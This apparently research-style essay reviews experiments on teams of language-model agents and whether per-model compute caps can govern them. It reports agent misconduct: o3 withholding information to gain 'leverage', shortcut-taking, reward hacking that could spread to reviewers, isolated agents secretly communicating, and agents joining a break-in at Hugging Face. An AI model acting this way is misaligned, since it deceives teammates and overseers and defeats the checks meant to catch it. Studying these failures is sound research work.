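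The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems but solved only four. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document that took the whole ten minutes to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, a one-line bug remained at the end, probably because nobody had enough time to find it.

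The experiment had no comparison group of people working alone, and many of the relays were short, so it doesn't prove that this way of working is hopeless. Players might also have improved with practice, since some had begun to label their notes or spend their turn tidying them for the next person. Still, the players could have solved the problems alone, so a lack of ability can't explain most of the failures. MAKER's calls received a ready-made step and a position that fit on three lines, while the relay players had to work out the steps themselves and explain them to strangers.

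Ought, the research group behind this work, also lists Mosaic on its project page, *Factored Cognition*. Mosaic is a web tool for splitting a question into a tree of smaller ones. It tested the assumption more strictly than the relay did, because each Mosaic user saw only one part of the tree, while relay players could read everything earlier players had written.

### Having models find the steps

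In the same paper, Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to automate the planning. They asked a team of GPT-4.1 mini agents to multiply two long numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The team then did the same with each part, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is an easy case, because schoolbooks contain many methods for splitting up a multiplication.

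Choosing steps is much harder for small models when the method is unfamiliar. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), models had to write a short program that fits given examples of inputs and outputs. Llama 3.1 8B solved 5 of 200 tasks directly. When it could first choose an intermediate result to aim for, and do so up to five times, it solved 15, but still failed more than 92 percent of the tasks. This is one of the few tests of a model that starts close to the competence floor, but it didn't compare the result with giving the model several direct attempts at each task.

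For stronger models, planning may be easier than carrying out the plan. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) reports eight attempts by GPT-5.2 to write a formal proof for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Every attempt used the same overall strategy as the human proof, but Rocq rejected all eight. The full proof needed about ten supporting results and 176 lines of code, and the model couldn't write all of them correctly in one go. Splitting up the work seems promising here, because the model can already divide it and Rocq can check each piece.

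*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of division on programs that come with a proof of correctness. One agent writes a program and states what should remain true while it runs. Software turns these statements into separate claims, and other agents try to prove them in parallel. If an agent decides a claim can't be proved, it asks for a change to the program. The proof checker Lean replaces voting, so the proofs don't need to match one another.

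The table shows the percentage of problems in the Verina benchmark each model solved. The single agent writes the program and proof, and revises them after reading Lean's error messages.

| Model | Single agent | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 |

Three of the four models did better as single agents than as teams, although the teams had up to twice as many turns. Most of the benchmark's programs are small, and dividing the work may help more on larger ones. On sorting algorithms, the team kept making progress over hundreds of calls and wrote and verified Heapsort, but Gloeckle and colleagues treat this as anecdotal evidence.

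Dividing a task well also doesn't guarantee that a model can combine the steps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a "composition gap" in maths, where success on a problem's separate milestones doesn't carry over to the whole problem.

### Business tasks and the weakest step

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to business tasks such as processing financial documents and reviewing contracts. They work for Lyzr, which develops AI agents. A planning module divides the task into small actions, and several different models carry out each one. MAKER requires replies to match exactly, but this system groups replies with the same meaning before counting votes. If the vote is close, it requests more replies.

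In one paper's calculation, five models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time produce a wrong majority about 0.1 percent of the time. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 replies, a 14,700-fold improvement. The method probably reduces errors, but such a precise figure deserves caution. The main calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, but nine different models in Kohli's experiment provided little more information than two independent votes would. Confirming an error rate this low would also require checking the results of millions of actions.

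Patel and colleagues also assume that a model gets each action right more than half the time. If it doesn't, they recommend dividing the action further or giving it to a more capable model. The second option implies that voting can't make up for a model's lack of ability.

In *Know the Ropes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how a single weak step can affect a team. The task was to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. GPT-4o mini alone found the best value 60 percent of the time with three items and never with eight. They then divided a standard method among three agents that used the same model. One agent added each new item to the existing combinations, another removed combinations that were too heavy, and the last picked the most valuable one.

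Before training, this team solved 18 percent of the problems with three items and 4 percent of those with eight. The method was correct, but the agent that removed heavy combinations often made mistakes, and its accuracy fell from 54 percent on short lists to 5 percent on long ones. After Li and colleagues trained that agent on 1,200 examples, the team solved 95 percent of the problems with three items and 70 percent of those with eight. Dividing the task made the missing skill much easier to teach. Training a single agent on the whole task had raised its score on eight items to only 3 percent.

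The same approach worked without extra training on a stronger model, o3-mini. Li and colleagues divided a textbook method for assigning workers to jobs among six agents. The team solved at least 84 percent of problems with 13 to 15 jobs, while a single direct attempt succeeded at most 11 percent of the time. Part of the improvement came from splitting one unreliable step in two. The team solved problems that its members almost always failed alone, but people had supplied the method.

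If people know the method for a task, ordinary software can often carry out the steps. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested this in a 3D scene editor where models turn plain-English requests into commands. A model with only half a billion parameters scored 27 percent when it had to write the whole command. When ordinary code identified the objects and the operation first, the model scored 85 percent, close to the 90 percent that Claude Fable 5.1 scored with the same help.

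The small model nearly caught up because it no longer had to do the parts it was worst at. The code could find the right objects only because people had already labeled them. When the models had to name unlabeled shapes themselves, the smallest got 67 percent right and the strongest got 100 percent, but this part of the test had only nine examples.

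## Why teams fail, and what working agent teams show

When teams of weak models completed long chains of steps, people had usually supplied the method. Most teams have to organise more of the work themselves, and researchers have collected thousands of records of such teams failing. Some companies have also described large teams that finished big projects.

### What went wrong in seven frameworks

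*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known collection of team failures. It tested seven team frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on programming, maths and general tasks. The teams failed 41 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the framework and the benchmark.

Six experts helped analyse the traces, which are complete logs of what the agents wrote and did. They built a list of faults from about 150 traces rather than starting with a fixed one. When three of them labelled the same traces separately, their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, then labelled more than 1,600 traces.

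The resulting list, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design problems make up about 44 percent of the labelled failures. The most common of these are repeating finished steps (15.7 percent), not recognising when to stop (12.4 percent) and ignoring the task's requirements (11.8 percent). Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32 percent, and poor checking for 23.5 percent.

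In one misalignment failure, a sub-agent had the information that a login required a phone number but didn't pass it to the orchestrator, which kept trying the wrong username. In a checking failure, ChatDev's reviewer confirmed that a chess program compiled but never tested whether it followed the rules of chess.

Some researchers conclude from MAST that organisation is the main problem and the models are good enough. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes most of the failures to coordination rather than to the models' capability. It also says the failure rates come from production, although they come from benchmarks.

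The labels don't support such a firm conclusion. They describe what went wrong in a trace, and a stronger model might have avoided many of those faults in the same framework. None of the 14 modes is for an agent that simply lacks the skill a step requires, so the shares can't show how often that caused a failure. Four modes could just as easily affect an agent working alone: the three common design failures and actions that don't match the agent's own reasoning. Together they make up 53 percent of the labels.

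Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which completed 25.0 percent of a set of programming requests. Clearer role prompts raised this to 34.4 percent. The rate reached 40.6 percent with a new structure that sent work back for revision until a chief technology officer agent confirmed that every complaint was resolved. These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, a sample small enough that chance may explain part of the gain.

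*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies a different kind of team, whose agents have private information and work for different people or organisations. Some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't happen in these teams because the agents don't share one. But an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may delegate work and then not use the result.

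### Mistakes in debates that succeed

Successful teams may make the same mistakes as failed ones, so studying failures alone can't show which mistakes matter. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. The debaters were open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the questions covered medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects.

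Agents made at least one error in 91 percent of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 percent. But the agents held on to a wrong view of the problem in 60 percent of failed debates and 8 percent of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones. These differences probably exaggerate the importance of recovering from errors, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition.

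Pitre and colleagues also ran the same questions under different set-ups, which gives better evidence about causes. On questions that combine facts from several documents, letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the team from three to seven agents didn't reduce failures significantly, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

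### What a pair loses by splitting a task

A team can fail because a task is too hard for its members or because the members work together badly. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the second problem separately. It extends the split-maze test of Davidson and colleagues to 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent can usually solve, such as mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. Two copies of a model each receive half the information and must exchange messages to find the answer.

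The "collaboration tax" is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of a pair of agents. Across 11 models, pairs lost 28 percent of the solo score on average. The weakest models lost about half, while GPT-5 scored 0.99 out of 1 alone and 0.93 as a pair.

Sun and colleagues also gave both halves to one agent, which had to combine them without a partner. The table shows average scores.

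| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (mazes and routes) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational (networks and family trees) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints (schedules and seating plans) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent lost only a few points when it had to combine the halves. Between 80 and 86 percent of the total loss appeared only when two agents had to combine them together, so the models could do most of the reasoning but communicated badly.

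Sun and colleagues found four ways the conversations broke down. In the first, agents made claims that neither agent's information supported. In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around them.

Agents also failed to ask for what they needed. Two GPT-4o mini agents working on a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues for seven messages, never asked each other a specific question, and got one of 12 answers right. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents ended a maze conversation after agreeing on the first move, without combining their maps. In another maze, one DeepSeek agent drew a combined map, but its proposed route went through a square marked as a wall. The agent ended the conversation in the same message, so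 its partner had no chance to check the route.

About two thirds of failed conversations had at least two of these faults. A language model labeled the faults, and four human experts who checked a sample agreed with one another only moderately on some of the labels.

A test of better instructions gives stronger evidence that the faults matter. Sun and colleagues told the agents to cite a source for each claim, ask their partner a specific question, write down the combined information, and redo the partner's work before finishing. These instructions recovered about 38 percent of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper reports an average score increase of 7.9 points in one place and 3.7 in another. The conversations took fewer turns but contained more text.

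A stronger partner helped more than the instructions did. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93. A mixed pair fell in between, at 0.71 or 0.76 depending on which model spoke first. Anyone who sees only the mixed pair's score could easily give GPT-4.1 nano too much credit.

Like the earlier mazes, these puzzles can't reveal new team abilities, but they show that working together causes a loss that a team must make up before it gains anything. The loss is largest for weak models, which the fifty-copy proposal would rely on. It occurs mainly when members have to share information, so copies that make separate attempts and never communicate would avoid it.

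### Agents that can't help and agents that don't

Good communication also requires agents to help when asked. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this in a simulated company of ten agents, all running on the same model. The company's 100 pieces of information start out divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can share pieces without penalty and keep a copy, and every agent has instructions to maximise the whole company's revenue.

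The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. A simple program that does this completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

To find out why models fall short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, but the agents had to ask for the right pieces. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of those the program completed.

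| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It could play the game almost perfectly when its colleagues' answers were automatic, but it often withheld information from them. In 39 percent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. One note described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared information readily but was bad at requesting what it needed.

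Yadav and colleagues also call o3-mini uncooperative, but this is less convincing. In the normal game it answered 95 percent of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. When software began to send every possible request, o3-mini's result fell by two thirds and it submitted fewer of the tasks it was ready to complete. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many messages.

The paper reports that explicit instructions roughly double the performance of models that lack competence. Its figures support this only for GPT-5 mini, which went from 79 tasks to 157, but the paper elsewhere classes that model as uncooperative. DeepSeek-R1, which lacked both competence and cooperation, improved by 78 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much clearer case of poor competence, by only 21 percent.

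A small bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's result from 34 tasks to 100. This suggests that some poor team results come from a model's behavior rather than a lack of ability, so a test without such a bonus could underestimate what the model can do.

Nothing worked well for GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest model. Explicit instructions raised the number of tasks it completed from 12 to 19, and hiding the other agents' revenues raised it to 25, about an eighth of what the simple program achieved. Extra time didn't help: its teams completed 10 tasks in 10 rounds, 12 in 20 rounds and 11 in 30. Each task only required finding and submitting four pieces of information, so this is good evidence that a group can fail at simple work when its members lack basic competence. However, the game has no comparison with a single agent, and a single agent that held all 100 pieces would have nothing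 to request.

### Anthropic's research system

Some teams work well enough for companies to sell them. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one that answers research questions. Claude Opus 4 plans the search and gives parts of the question to Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, which search at the same time and report back.

On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent. This is a relative gain; for example, a rise from 40 to 76 points would be a gain of about that size. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among its sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

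According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of difficult web searches, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's lead may therefore come from the extra computation.

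A better model can help more than extra tokens, though. Anthropic reports a larger improvement from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out another problem with such comparisons. They cite Ao and colleagues (2026), who show that if two systems differ in their tools, documents or length of record, nobody can tell whether the better result comes from coordination or from having more information. A research team reads more pages than a single agent, so its advantage could come from either.

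Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same information under five team arrangements and had it forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly. With only 100 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

Anthropic's agent team also has a strong model in charge. Its sub-agents run Claude Sonnet 4, which is cheaper than the orchestrator but was a capable agent on its own when Anthropic built the system. The result supports using teams for wide searches, but it provides little evidence about teams made up only of weak models.

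### A compiler and a web browser

Software projects come closer to the long-horizon tasks in question. Carlini (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, describes one in *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for about two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, to build a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build Linux, a full operating system kernel, for three types of processor.

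The team had no orchestrator. Each copy chose a task, left a note so that the others wouldn't take it, and merged its finished work into the shared code. The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini designed their working environment and put a lot of effort into the tests, because agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one.

The tests also let the agents divide the work. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, all sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and used the new compiler for the rest. This let different agents find and fix different bugs. A project without a trusted program to compare against would be much harder to split this way.

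The compiler passed about 99 percent of the tests in most standard suites. But it still needed GCC for one step in booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones.

Carlini had also tried the compiler project with earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. This is the most relevant observation in these accounts, because it suggests the team succeeded only once its members were good enough. However, Carlini mentions it only briefly, without scores, and doesn't report what a single Opus 4.6 agent could do with the same budget.

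Cursor, which makes software for programmers, used a much larger team. In *Scaling Long-Running Autonomous Coding* (2026), it describes how hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser. They ran mainly on GPT-5.2 and wrote more than a million lines of code in about a thousand files.

Cursor's first design gave all agents equal status and let them reserve files in a shared list. The agents often held reservations too long, so twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had planners find and assign tasks, and workers complete them without considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

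The choice of model also mattered. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 also planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for programming. These are the builders' impressions, and the amount of code is a poor measure of how well the browser works.

Both projects make it plausible that large teams of strong models can do weeks of work with little human help. But neither compared its team with a single agent given the same budget, so it's unclear how much the team structure contributed. Companies also choose which projects to publish, and they are unlikely to announce that a team of fifty weak agents produced nothing. Even if they published every such failure, it would still be unclear whether the models, the scaffold or the lack of good tests was to blame.

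### Cheating that could spread through a team

Carlini's worry about tests also applies to reviewers. An agent may find a way to pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, and its teammates may notice the cheating or copy it.

If a cheat did spread, it would undermine any plan that relies on agents checking one another. A reviewer that had learned the same cheat as the programmer would be more likely to approve it, and a majority vote might then favour it. The agents' errors would become correlated during the work, even if they were independent at the start. Adding reviewers would then help little, so a test that the agents can't see or change might be much more useful.

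Keeping agents apart should prevent such copying, but METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Anyone who counts parallel attempts as independent votes therefore needs to check that the agents worked separately.

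## How a per-model compute cap could deal with teams

A per-model compute cap does not limit how many copies of a permitted model people may run. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives regulators a reason to worry about this. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills, which it calls a patchwork AGI. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model.

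### The patchwork hypothesis and the analogy with firms

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator assigns one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. No agent could produce the report alone, because each has different tools. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to companies and research institutes, which take on projects that no single employee could manage. They also draw on Eric Drexler's 2019 *Comprehensive AI Services* model, in which very advanced abilities come from many AI services with limited jobs rather than from one general agent.

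Economics could push AI toward teams of weaker models. The best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers have a reason to sell specialized models. Common protocols make it easier for agents to find and use one another. Tomašev and colleagues think a smarter orchestrator could turn such a network into a patchwork AGI quite suddenly, and that people might not notice at first. A regulator who watches only training runs would be especially likely to miss it, since nobody would have trained a bigger model.

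The analogy with firms is weaker than it looks, because each person in a firm is competent alone. An accountant who can't weld can still spend three months on an audit, notice that a figure looks wrong, ask a colleague about it and remember the answer next week. The firm combines the specialties of people who all have more than enough general competence for long tasks. A weak model lacks that competence. Even the competent programmers in the relay experiment mostly failed when each had only ten minutes.

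Firms sometimes build complicated things out of very simple jobs. A worker on an assembly line may fit the same part all day, but an engineer designed the line. People also supplied the method that MAKER used to make its million moves. Drexler's services are narrow, but each is supposed to do its own job reliably. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for specialists that make up for one another's gaps, and least plausible for fifty copies of one model, which all have the same gaps.

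Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by its ability to "routinely solve tasks that no individual constituent agent can solve alone", across enough different fields. A team could routinely solve such tasks without any new ability, by making repeated attempts and selecting well among them, though it might be just as dangerous as a team with new abilities.

### What the limits count

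The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The presumption applies to each model separately and does not account for compute used in inference or the number of copies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model that worked unusually well in teams might meet those criteria.

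The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors would monitor. The agreement would also ban clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

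| Rule | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, new models | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft, new models | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| MIRI's draft, further training of a finished model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties for the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Safety and transparency duties |

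MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly. But as it explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, which may be too late. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and inspectors can check it by monitoring chips. MIRI acknowledges that training compute tracks ability only roughly and that the effect of extra inference is uncertain. Its reasons for choosing a cap of 10^24 FLOP don't include teams of models, although Scher and colleagues mention that future AI systems might act together to take control.

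Recent disclosures suggest that the higher thresholds already miss some very capable models. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A commenter on backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions.

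The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident because they relied only on a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those agents were not weak models, so the incident provides little evidence about the competence floor, but it shows that a training threshold can miss harm done by a large group.

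Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would impose costs on smaller companies. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures unless other companies' leading models, or the exceptions among Anthropic's own, are much larger than most Claude models.

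### Where the small models fall

The standard estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta reported about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Llama 3.1 8B therefore took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23, FLOP to train. The Qwen3 estimates in the table assume every model size was trained on all 36 trillion tokens.

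| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 63 percent below |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 28 percent below |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 times as much |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 times as much |

The two 8B models fall on opposite sides of MIRI's 10^24 FLOP threshold because Qwen3 was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama. An 8B model reaches the threshold after about 21 trillion tokens. The estimates leave out later training, which would have to add almost 40 percent to Llama's compute to put it over the threshold.

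All four models took far more than 10^22 FLOP to train, so under MIRI's draft even a new model like Qwen3 1.7B would need approval. All four are below the EU's threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.1 mini, which ran MAKER, or of GPT-5.4 nano, which ran the software committee, so outsiders can't check the models behind the two most impressive small-model results against either threshold.

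A model's position in the table also becomes a less reliable measure of its ability each year. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and adds that the recent trend looks much faster. Even at the slower rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in two years would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is about twice MIRI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model of early 2025. Because of this trend, the draft agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

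### Perplexity is another per-model yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by how well they predict text, a measure that takes better algorithms into account (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model's log-perplexity, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 50 percent.

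Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

The case for urgency is fairly strong. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

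Perplexity is no better than training compute at measuring a team's ability. Fifty copies of a model have the same perplexity as one, because averaging their identical predictions doesn't change them. Researchers also measure perplexity before the model learns to reason, use tools or follow instructions, all of which affect how well it works with other models.

Perplexity can even miss large improvements in a single agent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that time, models went from failing nearly all hour-long software tasks to running Cursor's week-long browser project. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, but most of the progress apparently came from later training.

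Kaplan shares this concern, since perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest auditors could make the scores comparable by using a shared set of test documents. They support limiting perplexity as part of a larger set of rules, but suspect that today's base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

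### A cap low enough for the orchestrator

A regulator worried about teams could keep the per-model cap but lower it. Żywot and colleagues found that tiny sub-agents did as well as larger ones when the orchestrator could reason, so the cap would have to keep the orchestrator below the competence floor. If no permitted model can plan a dangerous project, having many small sub-agents is much less useful. This protection is weaker for projects with a known method, because a person can supply the plan.

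The cap would also need a margin for the capability that models gain by working in teams. Choosing among eight attempts raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate on software faults to the level reported for Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. A regulator who had set the cap by testing single attempts would have underestimated the small model by about the size of that gain. The margin surely depends on the task, and it would be smaller where there is no good way to choose among attempts.

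MIRI is the clearest advocate of a low limit. It admits that nobody knows how much training compute dangerous abilities require, and concludes that the limit should be well below the models existing at the time, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A limit that low leaves some margin for models being more capable as a team than alone, though MIRI didn't choose it for that reason.

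However, the draft lets people keep using existing models, including those above 10^24 FLOP. A future team's orchestrator could therefore be the best model released before the agreement. If that model is already above the floor for a dangerous task, the cap can't change that. Delaying the agreement makes this problem worse, because each new generation of models released before it would also be permitted.

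The ban could seriously hamper harmless uses. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars by MIRI's estimate, so the ban would affect universities and start-ups as well as the largest companies. Monitoring would begin at a lower level, that of a 1B model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. MIRI concedes that too low a limit would waste a huge amount of value, and the draft leaves room for exceptions for safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks warns that a bill imposing safety duties at 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A ban at a tenth of that threshold would be far harder to pass.

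### Adding up the models in a team

A cap could apply to the combined training compute of all the models that work together. This fits the patchwork hypothesis well, because the specialists in a network are trained separately. Ten specialists trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP each would count as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's limit, although each is permitted alone.

The method fails for copies of one model. Fifty copies of Llama 3.1 8B come from a single training run, so their total is the same as for one copy, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding one copy of Qwen3 1.7B would bring the total to 1.09 × 10^24, just over the limit. The rule would forbid a pair of different small models but allow fifty copies of either, although nothing in the experiments suggests that the pair is more dangerous.

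Counting each copy separately would raise the total for the fifty Llamas to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But a company that runs fifty copies to answer fifty customers would get the same total, even if the copies never exchange a message. The regulator would have to know which copies work together, and that can change from minute to minute.

Even the simpler version would burden ordinary software. An office assistant may use one model to recognise speech, another to translate and a third to search documents, and its maker may not know how much compute went into each. A lawyer would also have to decide whether a model becomes part of a team when it calls a search engine that uses its own model. Experts still disagree about how to count the compute behind a single model, as MIRI notes, and adding up compute across several models would create more disagreements of this kind.

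Instead of adding up training compute, Tomašev and colleagues propose having agents trade with one another in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and the financial system, with safety standards for each agent and oversight of the whole network. That would address how agents interact, which a sum of training compute does not. It would also greatly restrict harmless agents, many of which are useful because they can search the web or pay for things.

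### Limiting inference or the size of clusters

A regulator could instead limit the inference compute that a team uses. A model uses about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it writes. Fifty copies of an 8B model, each writing 100 tokens a second continuously for a year, would produce about 158 billion tokens and use about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the amount at which MIRI proposes to begin monitoring training. Reading long histories could multiply the compute several times.

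A chatbot that runs on the same model and writes 1,000 tokens a day for each of ten million users would need about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP a year, 23 times as much as the team. A limit on total inference low enough to stop the team would therefore also shut down the chatbot. The amount of computation doesn't distinguish one coordinated project from millions of unrelated conversations.

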